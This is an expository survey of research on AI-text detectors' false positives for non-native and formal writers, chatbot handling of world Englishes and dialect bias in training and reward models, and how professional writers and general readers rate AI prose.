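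Those 18 essays had lower perplexity than the other TOEFL essays, which suggested an explanation. People writing in a second language tend to use a smaller vocabulary and simpler sentences, so a language model can predict their words more easily. Al Ali and colleagues later scored both sets of essays with a newer model and found average entropies of 2.50 for the TOEFL essays and 2.99 for the American ones, almost the same as the values in the invented example.

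To test the explanation, Liang and colleagues had ChatGPT rewrite the essays. When it made the word choices in the TOEFL essays sound more native, the share flagged as AI-written fell from 61.22% to 11.77%. When it simplified the American essays as if a non-native speaker had written them, the share rose from 5.19% to 56.65%. The fall is the more convincing result, because the detectors flagged the TOEFL essays less often even though AI had now edited them. The rise is harder to interpret, because ChatGPT had chosen many of the words in the simplified essays and flagging them was no longer clearly a mistake.

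The two groups differed in more than their native language. The TOEFL writers were answering questions in a language exam, while the American writers were about 13 or 14 years old and probably made spelling mistakes, which raise perplexity. Most of the seven detectors used GPT-2, a model from 2019. Liang and colleagues described the work as a pilot study with small samples, and the rates they reported are for detectors as they were in early 2023.

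### The same manuscript before and after editing

Park, Jeong and Kim (2026), in *Style as a Confound*, removed the differences in topic and writer by comparing each document before and after a native-speaking editor revised it. They used 135,389 documents that non-native speakers had sent to Wordvice, an English editing company, between 2018 and 2025. Just over half were academic manuscripts, and most of the rest were application essays. The median edit changed about 17% of the text.

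They ran 13 open detectors on both versions. The table shows the share of documents that each of six detectors flagged, using only the 104,752 documents from before 2023, when AI could have written almost none of the text.

| Detector | Originals flagged | Edited versions flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Log-likelihood | 99.6% | 99.7% |
| RoBERTa | 92.7% | 94.4% |
| RADAR | 75.8% | 70.1% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 24.7% | 30.1% |
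| MAGE | 21.9% | 8.9% |
| Binoculars | 0.1% | 0.1% |

Across all 13, false-positive rates ran from about 0% to 100% on the same human texts. (Elsewhere in the paper, some rates for the same years differ, such as 88.3% for RADAR's originals.)

The very high rates are weak evidence about non-native writing. Park and colleagues converted every detector's output to a scale from 0 to 1 and flagged everything from 0.5 upward, without calibrating on any human texts. For the log-likelihood detector, this means flagging every text with an entropy below 5.0. The American eighth-graders' essays averaged 2.99 by Al Ali and colleagues' measurement, so even allowing for the different language model, that cutoff would probably flag nearly every native writer too. Park and colleagues had no native-speaking group to test this.

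The changes after editing are more informative, because the threshold is the same for both versions. A native speaker's corrections more than halved MAGE's rate but raised Fast-DetectGPT's. If detectors simply penalized non-native English, all the rates should have fallen. One likely reason for the difference is that correcting a mistake makes a text more predictable, while replacing a plain word with a rarer one makes it less predictable. In Liang and colleagues' experiment, ChatGPT had mostly made the second kind of edit.

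Most of these effects are small. Scores from only 7 of the 13 detectors shifted enough to meet the usual standards for practical importance, and the amount of editing explained at most about 4% of the variation in score changes. One of the three researchers works at Wordvice. The study also leaves out the commercial detectors that universities buy.

### How current commercial detectors do

Al Ali and colleagues ran the essays from Liang and colleagues' study through Plagramme, a commercial detector. It flagged 23.1% of the TOEFL essays (21 of 91) and none of the American ones. The TOEFL rate is much lower than the 2023 average, but the gap between the two groups is still large. Plagramme's scores had almost no relation to entropy, so something other than predictability seems to cause the remaining errors.

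In Czech, researchers found no clear gap between native and non-native writers. The detector Plagramme wrongly flagged 2 of 100 essays by non-native speakers and 1 of 100 by native schoolchildren. Among more advanced writers, it flagged none of 29 non-native essays and 1 of 29 native ones. A detector the researchers trained themselves made many more errors, but it flagged fewer of the non-native essays (33%) than of the children's (38%). Non-native Czech was also less predictable than native Czech, with an average entropy of 3.48 against 3.19. Czech has many word endings to get wrong, and these mistakes apparently outweighed the effect of a smaller vocabulary. The direction of bias that Liang and colleagues described therefore doesn't hold for all second-language writing.

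*Identifying Bias in Machine-generated Text Detection* (Stowe, Afanaseva and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest recent test for English, covering 16 systems run on student essays. English learners' essays were more likely to be flagged as machine-generated, especially those by non-white learners, while most other biases varied from system to system. Pindrop, the company behind the study, says the effect for learners appeared in most of the systems but was usually small. Human judges were poor at the task but showed no significant bias against any group.

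Other tests found no gap under certain conditions. In a report on its own product, Turnitin, which sells plagiarism and AI detection, reported a significant difference between native and non-native writers only in texts shorter than its recommended minimum of 300 words, according to *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026). Hao, who works at the testing organization ETS, argues that carefully developed detectors need not disadvantage non-native writers, and cites a 2024 study by his own group that found no such bias in a large writing test. ETS has an unusual advantage because it knows the essay questions in advance and has plenty of genuine answers from its test takers, so it can calibrate a detector on the population that the detector will judge.

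The detector Pangram has produced some of the lowest false-positive rates. *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026) reports that it wrongly flagged 1 of 5,000 human abstracts. The abstracts aren't divided by the writers' native language, but a single error leaves little room for a hidden gap. If a fifth of the abstracts came from second-language writers, Pangram flagged at most one of those 1,000. Published abstracts are probably an easier case than exam essays, however. The trade-off for the low false-positive rate was that Pangram labeled between 26.5% and 45.2% of AI-rewritten abstracts as fully human, depending on the field.

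A detector's false-positive rate also depends on which labels count as an accusation. Pangram and its competitor GPTZero can both label a text "mixed". *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) found very low false-positive rates for both on essays from before ChatGPT. But GPTZero's rate rose about tenfold when the researchers also counted its "mixed" labels and less confident verdicts as accusations.

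Many second-language writers now face a different risk because they ask a chatbot to polish text they wrote themselves. Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, tested Pangram and GPTZero on 306 abstracts from 2013 to 2015, and neither flagged any. After Google's Gemini 3 Flash revised the same abstracts, Pangram flagged 64% and GPTZero 38%. AI had altered the wording, and the instructions asked for more than grammar corrections, so these aren't strictly false positives. Whether they are unjust depends on a school's rules. Karr and colleagues expect multilingual students to suffer most, which is plausible, but they didn't test such students as a group.

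Formality may matter more than native language. In *Amplifying, Not Learning* (2026), a detector whose threshold was set for a 1% false-alarm rate flagged 40% of a set of formal essays by native speakers, and a different threshold cut this to 5.5%. Across 56 detectors, those better at catching text from unfamiliar models also tended to flag formal human writing more often. A university could therefore include plenty of second-language essays in its calibration sample and still treat its most formal writers unfairly.

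### Which humans and which machine

Researchers who describe "AI language" also need a sample of human writing, so they face the same problem as detector developers. In *Beyond "AI Language"*, Rudnicka and Juzek (2026) criticize studies of AI language for often leaving the human writers undocumented. (Juzek also co-wrote the "delve" studies.) One of their examples is *Playing with words* (Reviriego et al., 2024), which compared ChatGPT's vocabulary with that of 126 TOEFL essays but gave no detailed information about who wrote them. In another study, most detectors classified TOEFL essays as machine-written.

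The choice of human writers can reverse a result. In *Same Origin, Different Verdicts*, Kirichenko (2026) reviewed 73 papers on detection and found that researchers mostly used whatever human texts were convenient. He notes that published studies disagree about whether AI text has a more or less varied vocabulary than human text, depending on the makeup of the human control group. Such comparisons can easily go wrong: in his own Russian corpus, a classifier given only the source of each text, and nothing about its wording, could separate human from machine texts almost perfectly.

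The sample of machine text is often just as narrow. Rudnicka and Juzek cite a survey of 44 studies of AI-generated text, only 15 of which used more than one model family. To see how much the choice of model matters, they gave six recent models the prompts that other researchers had given six older ones in 2024, then counted contractions such as "don't" and "it's" in the answers about health misinformation. The table shows the results for five of the models.

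| Model | Contractions per million words | Negative forms ("don't") | "Is" or "has" forms ("it's") |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 30,612 | 14,549 | 9,225 |
| Mistral Nemo | 7,505 | 932 | 5,251 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1,564 | 1,358 | 153 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 1,236 | 723 | 351 |
| GPT-3.5 (2024 data) | 120 | 13 | 104 |

Claude Haiku 4.5 used a contraction about every 33 words, and GPT-5.4 Mini about every 800. Chance can't explain much of this difference, since two separate runs of an older Mistral model gave 3,631 and 3,688 contractions per million words. The count doesn't include human writers, so it can't show which models are skewed. If some group of people used a contraction every 200 words (an invented figure), Claude Haiku 4.5 would overuse them sixfold and GPT-5.4 Mini would underuse them fourfold. A claim that "AI" avoids contractions, or that it overuses them, would then be true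 of only one of the two models.

Rudnicka and Juzek propose treating each model's output as an idiolect, linguists' term for one person's habits of expression. They suggest that training data, annotators' preferences and developers' instructions help form it. They acknowledge that the term could make models seem too much like people, and that a model's habits, unlike a person's, stay largely fixed within a version. They also say that instructions can't remove a model's idiolect, but their experiment doesn't show this, because they gave every model the same instructions. A request for formal prose might well eliminate most of Claude Haiku 4.5's contractions. Models released around the same time also used common words in similar ways, often resembling one another more than older models from the same company, so the category "AI language" has some basis too.

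People who judge texts without software also use different references. Morgenstern, Zimmerman and colleagues (2026), in *Contextuality and Contradictions*, collected 74 surveys from students in Vermont and 11,882 cases in which Wikipedia editors had marked a page as AI-generated. The students associated AI with neutral, unemotional prose, while the editors associated it with enthusiastic, promotional prose. Three editors placed about 70% of the tags, so the Wikipedia results may reflect a few people's habits. Still, the contradiction makes sense if each group was comparing the text with what people normally write in that setting, since neutral prose is expected in an encyclopedia but suspicious in a student's personal essay.

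## Chatbot replies judged by speakers of ten varieties of English

Developers who calibrate a detector on native speakers' essays treat native English as the norm. Linguists debated that assumption decades before chatbots existed, mostly because schools in Asia and Africa had to decide which English to teach. Whether a chatbot that answers a Nigerian user in American English is skewed also depends on which English is taken as the standard.

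### Who sets the norm for English

The linguist Braj Kachru divided the English-speaking world into three circles, which Bolton's *World Englishes Today* describes by the norms each follows. In the Inner Circle, which includes the United States, Britain and Australia, English is most people's first language, and the local varieties provide norms for others. In the Outer Circle, which includes India, Nigeria and Singapore, English is a second language with an established local role, and speakers are developing their own norms. In the Expanding Circle, which includes Korea, Iran and Saudi Arabia, people learn English as a foreign language and depend on British or American norms.

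Kachru's best-known opponent was the British grammarian Randolph Quirk. Quirk had written in 1962 that there is no single correct English, but he had changed his mind by 1988, when he lectured to language teachers in Japan. In *Language varieties and standard language*, Quirk (1989) argued that treating learners' errors as evidence of new varieties is dangerously mistaken, and that teachers who give up Standard English cut their students off from international communication. In a 1990 version, he accepted only American English, British English and perhaps one or two others, such as Australian English, as fully institutionalized, meaning fully described and with defined standards, and he knew of no non-native variety that qualified.

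Quirk had a reasonable point about learners. Someone with limited time for English who wants to deal with people from many countries probably gets more from a widely understood standard than from a local one. His test for institutionalized varieties is weaker, because it depends largely on whether somebody has published the dictionaries. Australia got its first inclusive national dictionary in 1981, so by his test Australian English had a better claim to be a standard in 1982 than in 1980, although Australians spoke much the same way in both years.

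Kachru replied in 1991 that Quirk was applying assumptions from monolingual countries to multilingual ones. He objected that Quirk blurred the difference between people who use English as a second language at home and people who study it as a foreign language, and that Quirk had no workable proposal for codifying an international standard. Quirk called Kachru's position "liberation linguistics", and Kachru called Quirk's "deficit linguistics".

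Quirk and Kachru were partly talking about different people. Quirk was concerned mainly with learners, and Kachru with communities that have settled conventions of their own. The hard cases are features that began as learners' errors and then became normal in a community. Kachru's side would judge these features by the community's current usage, and Quirk's side would judge them by native usage.

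### Doubts about the native speaker

Later scholars questioned whether "native speaker" is a clear enough category to set a norm. Davies, in *The Native Speaker in Applied Linguistics*, treats the difference between native and non-native speakers as learned, though deeply imprinted, and accepts that a child who starts early can be a native speaker of several languages. Dewey and Leung, in *English in English Language Teaching*, trace the ideal of native-speaker competence to the idea of a homogeneous nation whose language practices never change. Standard English is also hard to define. Jenkins (2006), in *Current Perspectives on Teaching World Englishes and English as a Lingua Franca*, found that the nearest thing to a definition was circular, since it defined standard English as what educated native speakers use and an educated native speaker as someone who uses standard English.

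The best empirical challenge to Quirk comes from research on international communication, the goal he himself set. Barbara Seidlhofer collected conversations among people from different countries who used English as a shared second language. According to Jenkins, she found early on that forms such as "she look very sad" and "informations" generally caused no trouble. One of the main causes of breakdown was native idioms that the listener didn't know. Native usage is therefore not always the best reference if the aim is to be understood everywhere, although these conversations can't show which forms work best in a contract or a textbook.

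Jenkins quotes one defender of the native speaker, the sociolinguist Peter Trudgill, who argued that even if native speakers don't own English, it stems from them historically and "resides in them". She also reports that most English teachers and examination boards still held a similar view, and that employers said learners and their parents preferred native-speaking teachers.

*Standard Language Ideology in AI-Generated Language* (Smith, Fleisig and colleagues, 2026) extends the dispute to chatbots. Standard language ideology, which Ugwuanyi saw behind the quarrel over "delve", is the belief that one variety of a language is correct or neutral. Sociolinguists reject it, arguing that other varieties have consistent grammars and can express just as much. They add that no real community speaks the standard, which is an idealization modeled on writing. Smith and colleagues acknowledge the traditional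 argument that a standard helps people understand one another and gives them access to education, but reply that these benefits have never been evenly distributed.

### What GPT-3.5 kept and dropped

Fleisig, Smith and colleagues ran the largest test of how chatbots handle these varieties, reported in *Linguistic Bias in ChatGPT* (2024). They gave GPT-3.5 about 50 informal messages in each of ten varieties: Standard American, Standard British, African American, Indian, Irish, Jamaican, Kenyan, Nigerian, Scottish and Singaporean English. For each variety, they chose ten distinctive features from linguists' descriptions, such as omitted articles in Kenyan English. Two reviewers then counted these features in the messages and in the model's replies.

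| Variety | Features in messages | Features in replies | Share kept | Change in share of texts with American spelling (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard American | 295 | 230 | 78% | +5 |
| Standard British | 291 | 210 | 72% | +29 |
| Indian | 73 | 12 | 16% | +36 |
| Nigerian | 44 | 5.5 | 13% | +43 |
| Kenyan | 90 | 9 | 10% | +34 |
| Irish | 26 | 1 | 4% | +26 |
| African American | 63 | 2 | 3% | +9 |
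| Scottish | 37 | 1 | 3% | +26 |
| Singaporean | 40 | 1 | 3% | +13 |
| Jamaican | 51 | 1 | 2% | +22 |

(The half feature in the Nigerian row comes from averaging the two reviewers' counts.)

The replies kept mostly vocabulary from the eight other varieties, and often the model had just repeated a word from the message. When a Kenyan writer mentioned *nyama choma*, a dish of grilled meat, the reply did too. The replies kept little of the grammar. Nineteen Kenyan messages left out an article where American English requires one, but only one reply did.

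The high figures for the two standard varieties are less impressive than they look because many of their features are ordinary grammar in both, such as the *-s* in "that helps". Eight of the nine American features that GPT-3.5 kept are also correct in British English, so a reply in either standard would score well in both rows. Spelling distinguishes the two better. About 45% of the British messages contained distinctively British spelling, compared with about 5% of the replies. British users were therefore also getting replies in a standard other than their own, even though Quirk had counted British English as a standard.

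The study also has no human replies for comparison. An American answering a letter from Nairobi would probably also use few features of Kenyan English, and few people would call that a fault. Fleisig and colleagues measured how much of each variety the model retained, which implicitly makes a correspondent from the writer's own community the reference. That choice is defensible, but it sets a demanding standard for a system that talks to everyone.

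Among the eight varieties, retention rose with the population of the place where each is spoken. Fleisig and colleagues suggest that larger populations supply more training text. This is plausible, but population is a rough measure of the amount of English text, since most Indians, for example, don't speak English. The comparison also mixes register with dialect, because the Kenyan, Nigerian and Indian texts were letters, the Singaporean ones were text messages and the American ones were Reddit posts.

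### How speakers rated the replies

Fleisig and colleagues then recruited native speakers of each variety, about 14 per variety on average, to rate replies to messages in their own variety. The raters scored each reply from 1 to 5 on nine qualities. When GPT-3.5 simply answered the message, replies to the eight other varieties differed from replies to the two standard ones as follows:

| Quality | Average rating compared with the two standard varieties |
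|---|---|
| Demeaning content | 25% higher |
| Stereotyping | 19% higher |
| Condescension | 15% higher |
| Comprehension of the message | 9% lower |
| Naturalness | 8% lower |
| Respect | 10% higher |

These percentages compare average ratings, not the number of insulting replies. If the average rating for demeaning content had been 1.6 for the standard varieties (an invented figure), a 25% increase would make it 2.0, which is still low on the scale.

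The averages also hide differences between communities. Among the eight non-standard varieties, speakers of Indian and Jamaican English gave the worst ratings for demeaning content, and speakers of Irish and African American English gave the best. Speakers of all eight except African American English saw more stereotyping than speakers of the standard varieties did. It is odd that ratings were higher for both respect and condescension. Fleisig and colleagues suggest that some raters may perceive a standard variety as more respectful in itself. If so, the raters partly shared the ideology that the researchers were investigating.

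Each group rated only the replies to its own variety, so both the replies and the judges differed between varieties. Some of the gap could come from groups using the five-point scale differently, or from the letters and Reddit posts prompting different kinds of answers. Having every group rate some of the same replies would have helped separate these effects.

Fleisig and colleagues also recruited their raters through Prolific, a survey platform that was open mainly to residents of wealthy countries. The speakers of Nigerian or Kenyan English therefore had to live abroad, probably mostly in Europe or North America. Emigrants may be more alert to condescension than people in Lagos, or more used to American English. Fleisig and colleagues knew of no effect on their results, but the reference population is closer to Nigerians living abroad than to Nigerians in general.

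### Asking the model to imitate

As a possible remedy, Fleisig and colleagues told GPT-3.5 to match the style and tone of each user's message. Ratings for stereotyping rose by 9% across all ten varieties, and ratings for comprehension fell by 6%.

Given the same instruction, GPT-4 scored higher than GPT-3.5 on comprehension (by 10%) and warmth (by 6%), but its stereotyping ratings rose by another 18%. The increase was larger for the two standard varieties, American and British English (39%), than for the other eight (14%). This narrowed the gap between the groups, so a developer who tracked only the gap would have recorded progress even though stereotyping ratings rose for both.

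Fleisig and colleagues tested GPT-4 only with the instruction to imitate, so the 18% increase does not measure how GPT-4 normally answered. Their figures for ordinary replies, including the 25% and 19%, come only from GPT-3.5.

### Newer models

Reusens, Borchert and colleagues (2024) tested somewhat newer models in *Native Design Bias* and measured accuracy instead of asking for ratings. They gave 124 people a task and the answer the model was supposed to reach, and had them write the prompt. Native and non-native speakers thus tried to convey the same thing in their own words, producing 12,519 prompts. Some tasks had an objectively correct answer. In one subjective task, the model had to work out the rating that went with a food review.

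| Model | Objective, native | Objective, non-native | Review rating, native | Review rating, non-native |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94% | 93% | 77% | 84% |
| Claude Sonnet | 87% | 87% | 77% | 79% |
| Claude Haiku | 87% | 86% | 75% | 80% |
| Qwen1.5 7B | 83% | 82% | 75% | 79% |
| GPT-3.5 | 82% | 81% | 76% | 80% |

On the objective tasks, native speakers did better by at most about one percentage point. On the reviews, non-native speakers did better with every model, by two to seven points. The models tended to read native speakers' reviews as more positive than the writers intended, especially when the writers had learned English in a Western country. The models may have taken a habit of polite enthusiasm literally. There was only one subjective task, so it is hard to know how widely the reversal holds.

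Telling the models whether the user was a native speaker had a clearer effect. When Reusens and colleagues labeled users correctly in the instructions, all five models did significantly better for native speakers on the objective tasks. When they swapped the labels, only GPT-4o and Qwen still did significantly better for native speakers. Some of the non-native speakers' disadvantage therefore came from the label "non-native" rather than from what they wrote.

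These small gaps don't contradict the larger ones in Fleisig and colleagues' ratings, because a model can understand a question and still answer in a tone the user finds condescending. The participants were also fairly proficient, since everyone needed English at the level of a high school or university degree. Dialect can matter more than whether someone is a native speaker. Ugwuanyi cites a 2024 evaluation by Lin and colleagues, who tested GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 and other models on reasoning problems in African American English. Almost all the models handled them less reliably than the same problems in standard English. All of these models date from 2024 or earlier, so the gaps in current ones may well be different.

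### How the standard enters training

At least three stages of development could push a model toward standard English. The earliest is the selection of training text. Developers discard much of the web as low quality. For GPT-3, OpenAI did this partly with a classifier that scored pages by how closely they resembled sources such as Wikipedia and books. Gururangan and colleagues rebuilt this filter for *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022) and ran it on articles from American high school newspapers. Articles from schools in wealthier, better-educated and more urban areas tended to score higher.

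OpenAI had chosen texts, not people, but in effect it had made the people who write Wikipedia and books the reference population for good writing. The newspaper test has the strength of holding register roughly constant, but schools also differ in what their students write about. Reusens and colleagues summarize the result as a preference for privileged dialects, which is a little stronger than a comparison of neighborhoods can support. Blocklists, which are cruder filters that remove pages containing certain words, have a similar effect. Smith and colleagues cite evidence that they disproportionately remove non-standard varieties of English.

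Toxicity labels are a second source. Developers use classifiers trained on these labels to screen training data or a model's answers. *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap et al., 2019) found that annotators were more likely to label tweets in African American English as offensive, and that classifiers trained on the labels repeated the pattern. Annotators who were told which dialect a tweet was probably in labeled fewer of those tweets offensive. The tweets were the same, so the difference came from whose conventions the annotators had in mind. A word can be an insult in one community and a greeting in another, so when an "offensive" label doesn't specify a community, the annotator chooses whose conventions to apply.

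The third stage is preference training. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested 17 reward models on a standard benchmark that pairs each prompt with a better and a worse answer. They removed the programming questions, which left 1,843 examples, and used rules to convert the text into African American English, changing first the grammar and then the spelling. All 17 models picked the better answer less often after the conversion, by four percentage points on average, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 of them.

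In one example, a user asks for a partner's iPhone PIN. When the question was in mainstream English, a reward model scored a refusal above an answer that revealed the PIN. After the conversion removed the word "is" from the question and made similar changes to the answers, the model scored the answer with the PIN higher. An assistant trained on such scores could be less safe for some users, as well as less polite.

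Mire and colleagues also compared the scores that each reward model gave to the two versions of a text. They repeated this with 2,365 pairs in which people had written both versions, mostly tweets and their mainstream equivalents. The results were very different:

| Texts compared | Reward models that favored mainstream English | Favored African American English | No clear preference |
|---|---|---|---|
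| Converted by rules | 17 | 0 | 0 |
| Written by people | 6 | 9 | 2 |

With the converted texts, the preference for mainstream English ranged from 0.44 to 1.03 standard deviations, which is moderate to large. With the human-written texts, more models had the opposite preference. Mire and colleagues attribute the disagreement partly to the tweets, which differ from the prompts and answers that reward models normally score. Another likely reason is that the conversion produces awkward text, which a reward model may penalize regardless of dialect. In an earlier validation of the spelling rules, speakers of African American English rated the naturalness of converted tweets at 3 out of 5.

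The same doubt applies to the finding that all 17 reward models scored a mainstream reply above an African American English one even when the prompt was in African American English, so Mire and colleagues' case for a bias against the dialect is weaker than their title suggests. The loss of accuracy is more worrying, since a reward model should recognize a better answer even in slightly unnatural English.

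### Erasure, caricature and what speakers want

A developer may accept that its model favors standard American English and want to treat other speakers fairly. If the model answers everyone in the standard, speakers of other varieties never see their own, which Smith and colleagues regard as a form of erasure. If it imitates each user's variety, it may produce a caricature. Outsiders can also use an accurate imitation to pose as members of a community or to borrow its language without credit. Smith and colleagues give the example of a "Gen Z" translator built on ChatGPT whose supposed youth slang is often African American English.

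The paper concludes that no single behavior is correct and that who gets to decide matters more. It argues that the communities concerned should have much of that power. This is reasonable, but a developer still has to ship some default, and the members of a community may not agree on one.

The raters in Fleisig and colleagues' study disagreed about ChatGPT's replies. One Nigerian was glad that it was almost responding "like people like me", while another felt a bit stereotyped. A Jamaican was impressed by how much patois the model understood. A Singaporean found the exaggerated Singlish, the local English-based creole, "slightly cringeworthy". An African American rater was somewhat disturbed by the idea of a chatbot reproducing African American English at all.

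A 2025 study by Finch and colleagues, which Mire and colleagues cite, provides more systematic evidence. Speakers of African American English rated a chatbot that used their variety as less trustworthy, and less appropriate for its role, than one that used standard English. A chatbot that answers these speakers in standard English is therefore skewed if the reference is how they write, but not if it is how they prefer a chatbot to write. Their preference might partly reflect what schools and employers have taught them to think of their own speech, or they might have been responding to a poor imitation. The preference could also be sensible, since people often use a dialect to signal that they belong to a group, and a chatbot doesn't belong to one.

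Preferences about voices may differ from preferences about text, because a voice always has an accent, while a written reply in standard English can seem to belong to no particular group. Ugwuanyi cites a 2025 study by Michel and colleagues, in which users from the Global South often felt alienated by the default accents of AI voice services.

The dilemma applies much less to what a model understands than to what it writes. Mire and colleagues cite interviews in which African American users described their frustration at having to switch to mainstream English before a system would work properly. A model that understood their usual English and answered in standard English would spare them that effort without imitating anyone. It would still leave out users who want answers in their own variety, but they could ask for them if the model could write that variety well.

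So far, models have often done badly when asked to write in a particular variety of English. Ugwuanyi describes an experiment by the linguist Maria Kuteeva, who asked ChatGPT-4 to rewrite an academic abstract in Nigerian English. Its version exaggerated the variety's features and borrowed heavily from Nigerian Pidgin, which is out of place in an academic abstract. Christian Mair, another linguist, noticed that ChatGPT often reverts to American English even when he asks for British.

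Mair argues that English in the age of AI is becoming both more uniform and more varied, which he calls the "standardisation paradox". As Ugwuanyi explains it, the uniformity comes from how developers design and evaluate models and from what users expect. The variety comes from huge training datasets that include Englishes from around the world, and from annotators in the Global South. But the annotators may add little variety. Ugwuanyi cites interviews with annotators in India, Kenya, Nigeria and elsewhere who felt bound by strict quality rules based on Western norms, which would filter out much of their own English.

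The two halves of the paradox have unequal support. In roughly 400 replies to the eight non-standard varieties, GPT-3.5 never used a feature of those varieties unless the user had used it first, which fits the prediction of uniformity. The evidence for greater variety is mostly about what models were trained on, and to some extent about what they can interpret or write on request. Small add-ons that adapt an existing model to a particular dialect, which Ugwuanyi mentions as a hopeful sign, could change that without retraining the whole model, but their developers would first have to decide whose Nigerian English or Singlish to collect.

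## AI prose judged by professional writers and by ordinary readers

Readers who share one variety of English can still disagree about a chatbot's prose because a few have trained as writers and most haven't. Choosing skilled or typical writers as the reference population makes little difference when researchers measure usage, since models differ from both in the same direction. The choice matters more for preferences, on which trained writers and ordinary readers disagreed sharply, at least about models from 2024.

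### Compared with what people write

Reinhart, Markey and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs write like humans?*, took two consecutive passages of about 500 words from each of 12,000 English texts in six categories: academic writing, news, fiction, speech, blogs, and film and TV scripts. They gave a model the first passage and asked for 500 more words in the same style. The reference was the human author's own second passage. This holds topic, register and author fixed.

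They then counted 66 features that the linguist Douglas Biber had used to describe how registers differ. GPT-4o had some of the largest skews:

| Feature | Example | GPT-4o's rate divided by the human rate |
|---|---|---|
| Present participial clause | "She left, slamming the door" | 5.3 |
| "That" clause as subject | "That he lied surprised her" | 2.6 |
| Nominalization | "development", "robustness" | 2.1 |
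| Phrasal coordination | "calm and order" | 1.9 |
| Passive without an agent | "The door was slammed" | about 0.5 |

The base versions of Llama 3 stayed close to the human rates. The post-trained versions shared GPT-4o's dense, noun-heavy style, and the larger of these were no closer to human writing than the smaller ones. The test favors base models somewhat, because they are trained to continue text. Still, the result agrees with the evidence on "delve" that post-training introduces much of the skew.

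GPT-4o used "camaraderie" 162 times as often as the human authors and put "tapestry" in 23% of its outputs. Reinhart and colleagues point out that such words seem ordinary in fiction but stand out in other writing. The ratios would presumably be much smaller if novelists alone were the reference.

*Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) scales each difference between model and human writing by how much two consecutive human passages differ, because a ratio doesn't show how large a gap is relative to the ordinary variation in human writing. By that standard, a model that varied much less than people do would also fail, even if its averages were right.

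Reinhart and colleagues' human texts mix professional work with blogs and transcribed speech. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) used participants in a user study, who are more typical writers, as its reference. Compared with the participants' own essays, essays written with language models had half as many pronouns, 14% more nouns and 33% more adjectives. So the models' prose is noun-heavy compared with either reference.

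Even among skilled writers, usage can differ from preference. GPT-4o uses the passive less than published authors do, which is a skew relative to them, but many editors would call it an improvement. Professional writers in the next study identified overuse of the passive as a fault.

### What professionals change

For *Can AI writing be salvaged?*, Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2024) paid 18 writers to edit 1,057 paragraphs by GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1. All 18 had or were studying for a Master of Fine Arts (MFA), the usual American graduate degree in creative writing. To get realistic assignments, the researchers took published paragraphs, mostly from *New Yorker* fiction, and had GPT-4o turn each into a writing instruction. They also told the models to avoid clichés and ornamental language.

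The writers made 8,035 edits, about eight per paragraph, and sorted them into seven categories that the researchers had built from eight writers' own labels. Awkward wording accounted for 28% of the edits, poor sentence structure for 20%, unnecessary exposition for 18% and clichés for 17%. The proportions were similar for all three models, and the writers' quality scores didn't differ significantly between models.

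Three of the writers edited the same 50 paragraphs. On average, a little over half of the text marked by one writer was also marked by another (0.57 on a scale from 0 to 1). When the researchers counted only overlaps where both writers gave the same diagnosis, the figure fell to 0.23. The writers therefore agreed moderately about where the prose went wrong and much less about why. They also differed in severity. One writer's median score for the unedited paragraphs was 7 out of 10 and another's was 2, although they read different paragraphs.

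Twelve of the writers later ranked three unlabeled versions of 200 paragraphs. The professionally edited versions ranked best, with an average rank of 1.5, followed by the model-edited versions at 2.0 and the unedited versions at 2.5. This is good evidence that trained writers can improve model prose by the standards of other trained writers. It doesn't show that all the faults are peculiar to AI, because the writers didn't edit any human paragraphs, and a good editor could probably find eight things to change in most drafts. Some of the habits seem peculiar to models. "Unspoken" appeared in about 15% of the model paragraphs, and phrases such as "a mix of" were rare or absent in the published originals.

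### Trained and general readers

The next experiment, reported in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025), added readers without this training. In it, 28 writers from top American MFA programs imitated 50 celebrated authors, from Ernest Hemingway to Han Kang, in passages of up to 450 words. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro got the same instructions, including 20 sample excerpts and an outline of the content. The same 28 writers, who never judged their own work, and 516 college-educated people born in the United States or Britain and recruited through Prolific then compared human and AI passages without knowing which was which.

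In a second condition, the researchers fine-tuned (further trained) GPT-4o on the complete works of 30 living authors, making a separate model for each. They cut the books into excerpts, had GPT-4o describe the content of each excerpt, and trained each model to turn the descriptions back into the excerpts.

| Question | AI condition | Trained readers who chose AI | General readers who chose AI |
|---|---|---|---|
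| Which is better written? | Instructions only | 27% | 57% |
| Which is better written? | Fine-tuned | 58% | 70% |
| Which is closer to the author's style? | Instructions only | 29% | 51% |
| Which is closer to the author's style? | Fine-tuned | 74% | 80% |

The percentages for the first condition come from converting odds ratios. Chakrabarty and colleagues report ratios of 0.13 and 0.16 for the trained readers and describe them as six- to eightfold preferences for human text. That wording makes the preference sound stronger than it was. Their ratio divides the odds of choosing the AI passage by the odds of choosing the human one, and in a choice between two passages the second is just the inverse of the first. If readers choose the AI passage with probability $p$, then

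$$OR = \left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^2$$

A ratio of 0.13 gives a $p$ of about 0.27, so trained readers chose the human passage nearly three times as often as the AI one. The same formula reproduces the probabilities the researchers report for the fine-tuned models. For trained readers judging fine-tuned writing, the 95% interval corresponds to about a 52% to 63% chance of choosing the AI passage, so their preference for it could be very slight.

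The two groups differed even more in how much their members agreed with one another than in their averages. Fleiss' kappa is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. For the quality of the instructions-only passages, it was 0.41 among trained readers and 0.08 among general readers. After fine-tuning, it was 0.67 and 0.12. A kappa of 0.67 implies that two trained readers would agree on roughly 84% of the pairs, so despite their overall figure of 58%, most pairs had a clear winner, which was often the human passage. The general readers' 57% reflects a small average preference among people who hardly agreed with one another.

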